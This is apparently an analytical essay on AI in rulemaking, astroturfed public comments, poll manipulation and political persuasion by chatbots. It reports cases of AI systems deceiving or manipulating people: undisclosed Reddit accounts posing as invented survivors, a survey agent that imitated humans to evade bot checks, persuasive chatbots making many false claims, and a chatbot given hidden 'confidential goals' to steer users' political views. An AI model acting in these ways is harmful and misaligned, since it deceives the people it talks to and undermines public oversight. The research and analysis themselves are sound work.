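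In January 2026, the news outlet ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation planned to use Google's Gemini to draft regulations. The department's rules cover aircraft, gas pipelines and trains that carry toxic chemicals. More than 100 employees had attended a demonstration in December, where the presenter said Gemini could do 80 to 90 per cent of the work of writing a regulation. He asked the audience for a topic, typed in some keywords and got a document that looked like a notice of proposed rulemaking. One employee recalled that it seemed to lack the actual text that would go into the Code of Federal Regulations.

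The department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, wanted rules to go from idea to a draft ready for White House review in 30 days, and said Gemini should take no more than 20 minutes to write a draft. "We want good enough," he told colleagues, according to meeting notes. The department had already used AI to draft an aviation rule, which had not yet been published. Two administration technology officials doubted the department's claim to lead the government in this field, and one called it "very much a marketing thing".

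By August 2026, the department was also using AI agents to sort public comments on proposed rules and detect whether they were favourable, according to SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026), which summarises a Bloomberg report. The department could therefore have one model write a proposal and another sort the objections to it. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026) mentions that the Treasury has reported a tool that picks out regulations to rescind and drafts the documents.

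### How a first draft sets the options

Reviewers can add a clause missing from a draft only if they think of it themselves, whereas a bad clause is there on the page for them to strike out. Suppose the council of an invented city receives a bill like Porto Alegre's, which makes users pay for a stolen meter if they failed to take adequate security measures. Many of the city's meters stand on the pavement, where the department installed them and where residents aren't allowed to build a cage. The draft doesn't exempt those residents, although someone who knew the streets would have exempted them.

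Suppose thieves take 1,000 meters in a year, 300 of them from pavements. If the department finds negligence in half of the pavement cases and charges 200 reais per meter, 150 households pay a total of 30,000 reais for failing to do something they were not allowed to do. Every clause in the bill is reasonable, so the committees approve it and the council passes it unanimously, without having voted on pavement meters. If the draft had included the exemption, a councillor who opposed it would have had to propose its removal in public and win a majority. Because the draft omits it, residents or their supporters have to notice the omission, propose the exemption and win a majority.

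Political scientists use the term "agenda-setting" for the power to decide which options come to a vote. Human drafters have always had this power, and they also overlook things. But a councillor can ask an aide which exemptions they considered and why they dropped them, and can't rely on a model's answer to the same question. Different aides would also make different mistakes, whereas if 500 councils ask the same model for a meter bill, all 500 bills may have the same gap, whether it comes from the training text, a political slant or chance.

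Fast drafting makes the gaps harder to find. If a thorough review of a transport rule takes one lawyer 80 hours, a colleague who produces a draft every 20 minutes can generate 240 in the same time. The department had lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees, including more than 100 lawyers. In *Don't Believe the Hype*, a memo for the advocacy group Public Citizen, Skerry (2026) argues that checking an AI draft properly, including for evidence it has missed, would probably take longer than having experts do the work from the start. Public Citizen opposes any use of AI in rulemaking, and the claim is a prediction rather than a measured result. It is plausible for a pipeline standard with thousands of pages of evidence, but much less so for a one-page ordinance.

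### Whether officials defer to algorithms

The classic evidence of automation bias comes from *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), in which Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students fly a simulated aircraft. Students with an automated aid noticed 59 per cent of the events it failed to report, while students without one noticed 97 per cent of the same events.

Officials who weigh advice about people seem to behave differently. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc) reports three experiments in the Netherlands. The first gave 605 citizens a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence about the teacher (Alon-Barkat 2021, an early version of the paper). Some participants learned that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert. The algorithm group was no more likely to follow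 the prediction, so the experiment found no automation bias.

The second experiment, with 904 people, also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. The effect was about the same whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert. The paper calls this selective adherence, meaning that people accept advice when it matches what they already believe.

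The third experiment repeated the design with 1,345 civil servants and found neither automation bias nor selective adherence. It took place soon after the childcare benefits scandal, in which Dutch authorities had wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud, partly on the basis of a discriminatory algorithm. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert. But civil servants may also differ from other citizens, or may have answered more carefully because they could guess what the researchers were looking for.

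*‘Just like I thought’* (2023) supports the idea of selective deference. In its experiment with a mock predictive policing system, Dutch police officers trusted and followed recommendations that agreed with their own professional judgement. Officials who do this may catch a faulty recommendation that surprises them, but they are unlikely to let a sound one correct their prejudices.

None of these experiments tested legislative drafting, and the Dutch ones may make review look easier than it is. Their participants had the contradicting evidence in front of them, whereas a councillor who reads a bill with a missing exemption has nothing to compare it with. In that respect the councillor is closer to the students in the simulator, who relied on the aid to tell them when something was wrong. Selective deference is a separate danger, because an official who wants fewer regulations will probably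 examine a draft less closely if it repeals a regulation than if it adds one.

### The case against relying on human oversight

Governments often respond to such worries by requiring a person to review the system's output. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examines 41 such policies and argues that people mostly can't do the checking required of them. The requirement then does harm by making a flawed system look safe enough to adopt. When something goes wrong, the reviewer takes the blame instead of the agency that bought the system or the company that built it. This could happen to the official who signs Diella's rankings.

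Green would keep human reviewers, but he would have an agency justify using the algorithm at all, show evidence that its reviewers can do their job, and submit both to public scrutiny before the system goes into use. An agency that drafts rules with AI could test its lawyers by deliberately leaving ten omissions in the drafts and counting how many they find in the time they normally get. If they found only two, their approval would offer little protection against omissions made by the AI.

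The Dutch results partly support Green's critics, since participants did not follow algorithms blindly and trained officials did better than the public. A draft is also easier to inspect than a risk score, because a lawyer can compare every sentence with the statute. And a rule with no responsible human would leave citizens with nobody to question or dismiss. These are good reasons to keep the reviewer, but Green's point about evidence still holds, because an agency that believes its reviewers are effective can test them.

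American courts also provide a partial check. Agencies must show reasoned decision-making. In Government Executive's *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (2026), Lauren McFerran of the AFL-CIO Tech Institute argued that a judge may doubt any took place if nobody can say how a model reached its conclusions. But judges examine the reasons an agency gives, and a model can write those too, as with Porto Alegre's water-meter justification, which was persuasive enough for a unanimous vote.

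### What small legislatures gain

Rosário's six-person team would normally have needed several days to draft the meter bill, and the water department never answered his request for help, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report republished by To Vima. A councillor in that position can use a chatbot to write a bill that the executive would rather ignore. With a few more prompts, the councillor could also ask how other cities handle stolen meters, or which residents a bill might treat unfairly.

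Bills written without AI are rarely original drafts by experts. Global Voices' *A Brazilian municipality has approved a bill written by ChatGPT* (2024) quotes an interview in which Rosário said that councillors often copy a similar law from another city. In the United States, a 2019 investigation by *USA Today* and its partners found more than 10,000 state bills over eight years that legislators had copied almost entirely from model texts, many of them written by industry groups. A chatbot's draft could well be less one-sided than those, and a legislator who uses it owes no favours to a lobbyist.

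### Disclosure, records and a second draft

Barry Finegold, a Massachusetts state senator who used ChatGPT to help draft a bill on AI, wants AI-written legislation to be labelled. A label would have alerted Porto Alegre's councillors, but Rosário expected them to reject a useful bill because of it. Readers will also learn very little from a label once most bills carry one. Ascher describes a more demanding form of disclosure in *Seeking Disclosure of AI Usage in Agency Rulemaking*. His organisation, Governing for Impact, asked a federal agency which product it had used for a proposed rule, what prompts it had entered, what output it had received and how staff had checked that output.

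Prompts and drafts are more informative than labels. Porto Alegre's prompts and drafts survive, so anyone can see that the negligence exception came from ChatGPT and that the staff kept it. In Washington, a lawsuit over cancelled humanities grants revealed that government staff had asked ChatGPT to say, in fewer than 120 characters, whether each grant was related to diversity programmes. Those prompts showed how little analysis the officials had requested. Other groups have sued for records of AI use in rulemaking, and they would not need to if agencies filed the prompts with each rule. Records also have a limit, because even a complete log of the meter bill's drafting would not mention pavement meters.

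Of these remedies, only independent redrafting is aimed at omissions. A second drafter gets the original request, without the first draft, and lists the provisions the law needs. The council then compares the lists and votes on the differences. A full second draft of a complex regulation could take months, but a list for a short ordinance might take an afternoon. A second model would take even less time, though it may have learned from much the same text and miss the same exemption. For the meter bill, a meter reader would be a better choice.

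## AI-written messages sent in citizens' names

Before officials adopt a rule, they usually invite the public to comment on it, and many officials treat the number of comments as a sign of what people want. When software writes the comments, the people named on them may have asked for help, approved the text with a tap, or never known the comments existed.

### The campaign against Southern California's gas-appliance rules

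On 6 June 2025, the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District voted 7–5 against two rules on gas heating. The district regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. Its staff had worked on the rules for nearly two years. Manufacturers would have paid a fee on each new gas furnace or water heater and faced rising sales targets for electric ones. The district estimated that the rules would prevent about 2,500 premature deaths.

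Before the vote, the board received more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules, though most items on its agenda attract only a handful. The emails came through CiviClick, a Washington company that advertises an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform", according to *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a *Los Angeles Times* investigation reprinted by GovTech. Public affairs consultant Matt Klink had hired the company. Its chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, said it had approached more than half a million people from its own database, or about 25 for every email the board received.

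Some of the emails looked odd to the district's staff. One thanked the executive officer, Wayne Nastri, for opposing a rule his own agency had written. Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that several came from a single CiviClick address but carried different people's names. Neither oddity proves forgery, because a real supporter can press "send" without reading closely, and advocacy platforms often send their users' letters from their own servers.

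Nobody outside CiviClick knows what part AI played in this campaign. Clevinger denies that the company used AI to write the messages, so the best-known case of AI astroturfing may have involved no AI-written text. He confirms, though, that CiviClick sells tools for personalising messages. QOSHE's *Does the public comment system have an AI problem?* (2026), a repost of a *Fast Company* article, describes how they work. The platform asks a person how, for example, a tax increase would affect their budget, and AI turns the answers into an email. The company also uses AI to predict who is likely to respond. Accounts of the case became exaggerated as they spread. A coalition of Californian local governments told legislators that "many" people had disowned their messages, but the district had found three.

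The funder is also unknown. Klink did not answer the newspaper's questions about who paid or how much. He runs his own firm and is a partner at California Strategies, a lobbying firm whose clients include Sempra, the parent company of the Southern California Gas Company (SoCalGas). SoCalGas was a leading opponent of the rules. The connection is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't show that Sempra or SoCalGas paid for the emails.

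### Whether the emails changed the vote

Two of the seven opponents would have had to vote the other way for the rules to pass. Klink said that the platform "made the ultimate difference", but he said it in a sponsored article. People inside the agency told the *Los Angeles Times* that the emails almost certainly influenced the board. Their account is more persuasive, but they did not say that the emails decided the result.

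The board had other reasons to vote no. In the weeks before the vote, the federal prosecutor Bill Essayli warned that his office would challenge any ban or penalty on gas appliances in court. The threat was credible because in 2023 a federal appeals court had struck down Berkeley's ban on gas in new buildings. Klink counted almost 40 local governments and nearly 100 business and community groups that opposed the rules. About 250 people joined the board meeting, where many opponents objected to the cost of refitting their homes or worried about the power grid. One board member, V. Manuel Perez, said he voted no because of the burden on homeowners and small businesses (Office of Supervisor V. Manuel Perez, *Supervisor V. Manuel Perez Stands with Local Policymakers in the Coachella Valley*, 2025).

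SoCalGas and its allies had organised some of this opposition by urging mayors to send letters and pass resolutions. Legal Planet's *A.I. Pollution in the Air* (2026) notes that opponents wrongly called the rules a "ban" on gas appliances. The rules might well have failed even without the emails, but the emails could also have strengthened the other causes, by convincing a member who already worried about costs that thousands of voters shared the worry.

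### What five replies can show

The district asked 172 of the people named on the emails whether they had sent them. Of the five who answered, two confirmed that they had and three knew nothing about the emails.

If those five were a random sample of all the senders, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the share of unauthorised messages would be about 15 to 95 per cent, or roughly 3,000 to 19,000 of the 20,000 emails. If the true share were 15 per cent, three or more denials among five people would occur only about one time in 40, and if it were 95 per cent, three or fewer would be equally rare.

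Even that range is too optimistic, because the five people chose to reply. If only 10 per cent of the messages were unauthorised, 17 of the 172 people had their names misused, and three angry replies from them plus two from the 155 genuine senders would produce the district's result. If 90 per cent were unauthorised, three replies from the 155 victims and two from the 17 genuine senders would produce the same result. The other victims might have taken the district's query for spam. The five replies are therefore consistent with both a minor problem and a massive one.

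A larger mailing would have reduced the margin of error but left the replies just as unrepresentative. Narrowing the margin to five points would have required about 380 replies (1.96² × 0.25 / 0.05² = 384, slightly fewer for a group of 20,000). At the same response rate, the district would have had to contact about 13,000 people. It would have done better to pick 100 names at random and pursue each person by telephone, letter and, if necessary, a visit. If 90 people answered and 54 denied sending anything, the share of the 100 who had sent nothing would lie between 54 and 64 per cent, depending on the ten who did not answer. Sampling error would add about ten points on either side, but the estimate would still be precise enough to show whether forgery was widespread.

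People also forget what they have clicked on. A prosecutor could demand CiviClick's records, which should show what each person saw and clicked, and when. The company denies sending any email without consent, and the records could also clear it.

A campaigner at the Sierra Club, an environmental group that backed the rules, reached four more people on the list, who all said they had sent nothing. How he chose them is unclear, so their answers can't simply be added to the other five. Supporters of the rules have also published a tool that lets residents search for comments in their own names, according to CleanTechnica's *Advocates Call on California Attorney General, LA District Attorney to Investigate AI*. The tool may uncover more forgeries, but it can't show how common they are, because people who find nothing wrong have no reason to report it.

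In mid-March 2026, Takemura reported that no formal investigation had begun. That month, 22 state and local officials asked the attorney general and four district attorneys to open one, according to the Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026). No investigation appears to have been announced since.

Evidence of forgery is stronger in the San Francisco Bay Area, where a coalition organised by a business group used a similar platform, Speak4, to email another air district's board. The *San Francisco Chronicle* confirmed that at least ten of the emails were sent in people's names without their consent. Because the emails went privately to board members, the people named had little chance of finding out until a watchdog group obtained 85 of them, as CleanTechnica's *Advocates call for investigation into AI campaign* (2026) reports.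 In North Carolina, two county commissioners discovered a similar problem when they replied to emails supporting a gas pipeline and the constituents did not know what the commissioners were talking about.

### Fake comments before and after language models

Mass forgery of public comments predates language models. In 2017, the US Federal Communications Commission asked for comments on repealing its net neutrality rules, which barred internet providers from favouring some traffic over other traffic. It received 22 million, of which about 18 million were fake. New York's attorney general reported in 2021 that broadband companies had funded a campaign that produced millions of fake comments for repeal, and that one college student had submitted more than seven million against it. The state fined several of the marketing firms responsible.

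Many of those comments repeated the same sentences, which helped analysts find them. Kunst, Bierwiaczonek and colleagues (2026), in *Puppets or partners?*, describe this as an old trade-off, in which a campaign could send many messages or avoid detection but struggled to do both, because sending many messages required templates. A language model removes the trade-off by writing each letter from scratch.

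In 2020, the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner tested whether legislators would notice AI-written letters. They had GPT-3, a forerunner of the models behind ChatGPT, write letters on six issues, including guns, abortion and taxes. They sent a random mix of these and human-written letters to about 7,200 state legislators and compared the reply rates for the two kinds. On three issues, the rates were statistically indistinguishable. On the other three, the rate for AI-written letters was only about two percentage points lower. A reply doesn't prove that anyone believed the letter, as many offices answer everything. But staff would probably have ignored far more of the AI-written letters if they had recognised them as fakes. Current models write much better than GPT-3 did.

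### AI agents in opinion polls

AI can also fake responses to opinion polls, which a legislator who distrusts constituents' messages might consult instead. Many polls now rely on people who sign up online and receive small payments. In a 2025 study, the political scientist Sean Westwood built an AI agent to take such surveys. For each survey, he gave it an invented person's age, education, income and politics, and it kept its answers consistent with them. It imitated human reading times, mouse movements and typing errors, and passed 99.8 per cent of the checks that researchers use to catch careless or automated respondents.

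Westwood calculated that between 10 and 52 such responses, at about five cents each, could have reversed the predicted winner in seven national polls before the 2024 presidential election. The numbers are small because the race was close. If one candidate leads by 808 to 792 in a poll of 1,600 people, 17 false answers are enough to put the other ahead. Such a reversal is less serious than it sounds, because a one-point lead is well within the poll's margin of error. Lifting the trailing candidate from 49.5 to 54.5 per cent would take about 176 false answers. These would still cost less than nine dollars, although the operator would also need 176 accounts on the panel.

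Westwood demonstrated a weakness but did not find that anyone had used it in a real poll. Pollsters can defend against it by choosing addresses at random and inviting residents by post, so that an operator can't volunteer invented people. This costs much more per answer, so the cheapest polls will probably remain the easiest to corrupt.

### Undisclosed AI accounts and the warning about swarms

Officials and journalists also judge opinion by what people write online. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran AI accounts on Change My View, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The accounts posted more than 1,700 comments. Some posed as people such as a male rape survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. For some replies, the researchers first used another model to infer the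 user's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier posts.

The forum's rules prohibited undisclosed AI comments, and its members learned of the experiment only after the researchers had told the moderators. After the outcry, the researchers decided not to publish their results. Such comments harm members' control over their own views even if they change those views only slightly, because someone who reconsiders an opinion after reading an invented survivor's story has relied on evidence that does not exist.

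Those accounts worked separately, and the researchers reviewed their comments. In January 2026, Kunst and 21 other researchers warned in the journal *Science* about a more ambitious method, "malicious AI swarms". A swarm is a group of AI agents that have lasting identities and memories, pursue a common goal, and adjust to people's reactions with little supervision. If 1,000 agents each post ten times a day, they produce 10,000 posts without repeating a sentence. They can also agree with one another, so a reader who isn't persuaded by any single argument may still conclude that most people hold the view they promote.

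The warning is mainly about what swarms could do. Earlier influence campaigns achieved less than many people assumed. Gregory Eady and colleagues studied Russian accounts on Twitter during the 2016 US election. In a 2023 paper, they reported that 1 per cent of users accounted for 70 per cent of exposures, and they detected no meaningful link between exposure and changes in attitudes or voting. Like those accounts, swarms would have difficulty reaching people who do not already agree with their message. They may be better at joining communities than the Russian accounts were, but nobody has measured that in an election.

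### Cyborg propaganda

Kunst and colleagues use the term "cyborg propaganda" for campaigns in which many verified people, rather than fake accounts, post AI-written versions of a central organiser's message. The organiser enters an instruction such as "oppose the new tax bill". Software analyses each participant's past posts and writes a version in that person's style, which the participant publishes with a couple of taps. The system then tracks which versions get the most reactions and adjusts the next instruction.

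Parts of such a system already exist. LogiVote, a commercial platform that writes distinct comments for supporters to post, has confirmed clients in Israel, Georgia and Portugal. For several other products, the paper relies on promotional material as evidence of what companies say their software can do. It is unclear how often campaigns use the complete system.

Supporters can argue that this lets ordinary people pool their influence. Companies and wealthy residents have long paid professionals to write for them. In Britain, Hannah and Paul George created a service called Objector after spending, by their own estimate, hundreds of hours opposing a plan to turn a nearby building into a mosque. It searches a planning application for possible grounds for objection and writes the letter in minutes. Someone with a very different cause, such as a tenant fighting a polluting warehouse, could use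 the same tool.

Christopher Cabaldon, a Californian state senator, told Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI* that the effort of commenting shows officials what matters to people, and that AI can reduce that effort to zero. This concern has some merit, but effort is an unequal measure of how much people care. Spending an evening on a letter is much easier for a retired lawyer than for a cleaner with two jobs and limited English, even if the cleaner cares more about the rule.

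The dispute is easier to settle for particular letters than for the technology as a whole. A tenant might tell a chatbot in Spanish that her gas heater makes her son cough, and ask it to write to the air district in English. The facts and the request are hers, and the district's board learns something it did not know. Another resident might get a notification falsely saying that the board will "ban" gas heaters, and press "send" on a letter to which the software adds an invented paragraph about her grandmother's heating bills to suit her profile. She has consented, but the board receives false evidence for a view she formed from a false description. CiviClick's questionnaire, as the company describes it, falls between these cases, because the resident supplies the facts while the client chooses the question and the conclusion.

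Varied wording can mislead even when every fact is true. A petition with 5,000 signatures shows a board that 5,000 people agreed to one text. If the same people send 5,000 different letters, the board may believe that each of them came up with the argument independently. According to Kunst and colleagues, the deception lies in the hidden central direction, since the people are real. An organiser could remove the deception by publishing the instruction, the funder and the number of participants, and the board could then treat the letters as a petition.

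The paper proposes making this compulsory by regulating the platforms as political action committees, the American campaign groups that must report their donors and spending. Nobody would lose the right to post. But a tenants' union using the same software as a gas company would have to file the same reports without lawyers to prepare them, so the rule would need a spending threshold. The paper also calls for researchers to have access to platforms' data, and for international standards that penalise platforms for amplifying centrally coordinated content.

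### Checking senders without excluding them

The South Coast district is considering human verification for every submission. Strict identity checks would stop most forged names. But, as on Gaitana IA's platform, they would also shut out people without documents and deter people with reason to hide their identity, such as a refinery worker who reports a leak. Nader Afzalan, one of the planners in *Planning Magazine*, suggests verifying people first and letting them comment anonymously. Kelly Hickler, another of the planners, prefers light checks such as asking for a postcode. Residents could easily pass a postcode check, but so could an operator whose mailing list includes their addresses.

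Automatically emailing each sender to confirm their comment would cost little and would reveal when someone had misused a real person's email address. It would not catch invented people with invented addresses. Officials would also still need to accept letters and spoken comments from people without email. None of these checks would stop cyborg propaganda, because its participants are real people and would pass.

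Sampling burdens the public less. If 5 per cent of a campaign's messages are unauthorised, checking 59 randomly chosen senders gives a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.95), whether the campaign sent 20,000 messages or two million. This works only if staff reach nearly everyone they select. People who move often or share a telephone are harder to reach, and anonymous commenters may be impossible to contact. An agency that treated silence as proof of fraud would therefore discard many genuine comments from poorer residents.

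Some American agencies are instead considering systems to screen out comments that may be AI-generated, according to Political Wire's *AI-Powered Emails Invade Public Comments Process* (2026). AI use is the wrong target, because screening for it could block the tenant's AI-written letter about her son and let through a forged letter written without AI. It could also be unfair to people who used no AI. In 2023, researchers at Stanford University ran seven AI-text detectors on 91 English essays by non-native speakers, and the detectors wrongly labelled an average of 61 per cent as AI-written. Newer detectors may do better, but people whose comments were wrongly screened out would still lose their say without knowing it.

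### California's bot laws

California has required some bots to identify themselves since 2019. The law covers bots that deceive people to sell something or to influence a vote in an election, according to *SB 1159* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of Cabaldon's later bill. A vote by an air-quality board is not an election, so the law would not have applied to the South Coast campaign even if bots had sent every email.

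The Assembly passed Cabaldon's bill, SB 1159, by 74 votes to 0, and the Senate's final vote was 37 to 0, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1159* (2026). The governor signed it on 30 September 2026, and it should take effect on 1 January 2027, the usual date for Californian laws signed this year. Under the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026), AI systems do not count as persons or members of the public in the state's main laws on public records, open meetings and rulemaking. According to the committee's analysis, no agency treated them as such anyway, so the effect of this part is unclear.

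The more useful part prohibits anyone from knowingly using AI to pretend that a real person contacted a government agency. If CiviClick used no AI, as it says, the prohibition would not apply even to forged messages, and other laws on fraud or identity theft would have to cover them. It would not apply to cyborg propaganda either, because the participants really did contact the agency. The section also sets no penalty. Agencies may use the detection tools that another California law requires large AI developers to provide, but the committee says those tools are for images, audio and video, and most public comments are text.

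Two civil liberties groups, Oakland Privacy and the First Amendment Coalition, opposed the bill. They pointed out that Californians may speak at local meetings under an alias, and feared that officials would question commenters or dismiss an inconvenient request by declaring its author an AI. The legislature responded by adding an exception for people who use AI for their own participation, including through assistive technology for disabled people. But the amount of participation must be "reasonably consistent with ordinary participation by a natural person". A journalist who uses AI to send the same records request to 400 cities might fail that test, and a city that wanted to withhold its records would have a reason to claim that the journalist did.

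### Weighing arguments instead of counting them

Fake comments have much less influence if officials judge the arguments and ignore how many comments make them. Twenty thousand versions of "electric heaters cost too much" would then count as one argument, which staff could check against the price of heaters and rewiring. Officials could give anonymous comments the same consideration as signed ones, and nobody would have to prove who they were.

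This approach is biased towards comments that look like expert evidence. A gas company can commission a cost study, while a resident may have only an account of one winter's bills. AI help could narrow that gap, provided agencies do not discard the resulting comments as AI-written. Agencies may also be returning to counting comments. According to SEJ, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, uses AI to judge whether each comment supports or opposes a proposed rule. If staff read only the totals, 20,000 coordinated emails will be as effective as before.

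Elected board members also have good reason to care how many people a rule would hurt, but voluntary comments are a poor way to find out, even when all are genuine. A board could instead write to randomly chosen households, explain the proposal and its costs, and pay people for their time. About 400 completed responses would give a five-point margin of error. Renters and shift workers would have the same chance of selection as homeowners, and an organiser could not add anyone to the sample by sending 20,000 emails.

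## Chatbots that argue for a political view, openly and covertly

Chatbots can change people's political views, and in experiments they do this better than professional campaigners. In most of these experiments, researchers paid people to discuss politics with a chatbot that openly took a side. A company that wanted to influence its users secretly would find this harder, because few everyday conversations touch on politics and users may notice a chatbot that keeps steering the conversation there.

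### What makes a chatbot persuasive

The largest of these experiments involved 76,977 people in Britain, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a policy on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed it with a chatbot instructed to persuade them, and rated it again. On average, the conversation moved them about nine points towards the chatbot's side. Simon reports that the conversations were 41 to 52 per cent more effective than a single written message, depending on the model.

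Post-training made the biggest difference, raising persuasiveness by as much as 51 per cent. In one method, the researchers trained a second model on more than 56,000 earlier conversations to predict which replies would change minds. The chatbot then wrote 12 or 20 replies at each turn, and the second model picked the one it rated most persuasive. This method made a small, freely available model about as persuasive as OpenAI's August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Developers' ordinary post-training can also make a model more persuasive. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August version, while the researchers estimated that a tenfold increase in a model's scale would add only 1.6 points.

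Prompting made the models up to 27 per cent more persuasive. The most effective of eight strategies was to tell the model to use as many facts and as much evidence as it could. Personalisation added less than post-training, prompting or scale, although it has worried people most since the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a consultancy used millions of Facebook users' data for political campaigns. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) likewise found no clear evidence that tailored messages persuaded American participants more than a generic one. It also found no clear advantage for interactive exchanges, so the advantage of conversation over a written message is less certain than it appears from the British figures.

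The methods that made chatbots more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. The British researchers had another model check more than 466,000 claims, after comparing a sample of its ratings with those of professional fact-checkers. The model rated 81 per cent of the claims as accurate. It rated 62 per cent of claims by the March version of GPT-4o as accurate when the researchers told the chatbot to concentrate on facts, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. In the most persuasive set-ups, a chatbot made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, and 30 per cent of them were inaccurate.

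David Rand, one of the researchers, suspects that a chatbot pushed to supply more and more facts runs out of true ones and starts inventing them, according to Waldron (2026) in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*. When the researchers told a model to fabricate information, it made more false claims but did not become more persuasive, which supports the idea that the falsehoods are a by-product. A campaign willing to check its chatbot's claims might therefore lose little persuasiveness by doing so.

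### A contest with debaters and canvassers

Training and money do not seem to make people as persuasive as AI models. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), 6,923 people took part in 18,978 text conversations with AI models or human persuaders. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the issues, were paid to research them for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI models moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm.

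The models' advantage over human debaters came largely from speed. The models replied in less than a second with 294 words on average, while a debater took 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited a model to roughly the debaters' speed and length, its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it did no better than debaters who had spent two four-hour sessions studying and practising against the AI.

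These figures cast doubt on whether even open argument of this kind persuades by giving people reasons they can inspect and reject. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes, so 37 claims amount to one every 23 seconds, which leaves little chance to check any of them. Participants were also poor at detecting falsehoods, since the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up.

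In the final experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with people who had chatted about something unrelated, those who had talked to an AI model gave 21 pence more and those who had talked to a canvasser gave seven pence more. Another set of experiments showed that chatbots could increase the share of people who signed a real petition by almost 20 percentage points. However, Hackenburg and colleagues note that conversations full of facts, which change opinions most, have been less effective at getting people to act politically.

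Most of the effect on opinions also wore off. In a follow-up five to ten months later, the AI models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. A campaign could still benefit if the conversation took place the day before an election.

### Chatbots during real election campaigns

Opinions about candidates are often firmer than opinions about policies. Rand and other researchers tested whether chatbots could shift opinions about candidates in the United States in 2024 and in Canada and Poland in 2025. Two months before the American election, a chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. A chatbot that argued for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. The 3.9-point shift was about four times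 the effect of traditional advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020, Waldron reports. In Canada and Poland, chatbots moved opposing voters by about ten points.

The 2,306 American participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's press release about the research, *Artificial intelligence* (2025). The chatbots were much less persuasive when the researchers stopped them from using facts. In all three countries, chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims, despite instructions to keep to the facts. Two campaigns could therefore give the same model the same instructions to keep to the facts and still mislead voters to different degrees.

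Persuasion of this kind can also improve people's beliefs. Waldron describes a related experiment in which chatbots reduced belief in conspiracy theories even when participants thought they were talking to a human expert. A small charity or a candidate without money could use the same technique to compete with better-funded rivals.

Reaching voters is still expensive, however. Simon cites an estimate that a chatbot campaign would spend $48 to $75 per voter persuaded, including the cost of reaching people, compared with about $100 for traditional methods. That saving is useful but would not transform campaigning. A company whose chatbot people already use every day would not have to pay to reach them, so covert influence by such a company is worth testing separately.

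### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

The best evidence comes from *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026). The three political scientists built a chatbot service with web search, voice and image features like those of commercial products, and invited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. Participants spent four weeks getting used to the service before the experiment began in August 2026.

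The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. For eight weeks, 1,422 of them used a chatbot with a hidden instruction to argue against their existing view of universal basic income (UBI), a regular payment from the government to everyone, whether or not they work. Another 1,106 used the same chatbot without the instruction. The remaining 632 did the same, but at the end they had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view. The researchers paid everyone to have at least ten conversations a week on any subjects they liked.

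The hidden instruction was in the system prompt, under the heading "Private confidential goals". If the conversation already touched on jobs, money, taxes or automation, the chatbot was to add one or two sentences for or against UBI, at most once per conversation. If no opening arose, it was not to mention UBI. For example, if a user asked about retraining after a redundancy, the chatbot could answer the question and then mention that some people see a basic income as a cushion for workers between jobs. Another model checked whether each insertion sounded natural and could delete a closing paragraph that seemed forced.

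The researchers chose UBI to make the task easy, because few Americans have firm opinions about it and it is relevant to many everyday subjects. Even so, only a third of the covert group had seen it mentioned after five weeks. The researchers then added an economics story to every user's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. By the end, 60 per cent of the group had seen at least one mention, but the chatbot had raised UBI in only about 3.4 per cent of the group's conversations.

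Covert persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary), or about a twentieth of a point on a five-point scale. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or about half a point. When the researchers counted support for a payment of $1,500 a month as a vote for it, the covert chatbot shifted the vote by one percentage point and the open chatbot shifted it by 21.

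### Why the covert chatbot did so little

Low exposure is only part of the explanation. If the chatbot affected only the 60 per cent of people who saw a mention of UBI, its average effect on them was 0.034 / 0.60, or about 0.057 standard deviations. Velez and colleagues used a stricter criterion, counting only people for whom the chatbot had clearly argued its assigned side, and estimated an effect of 0.068. Both figures are less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation.

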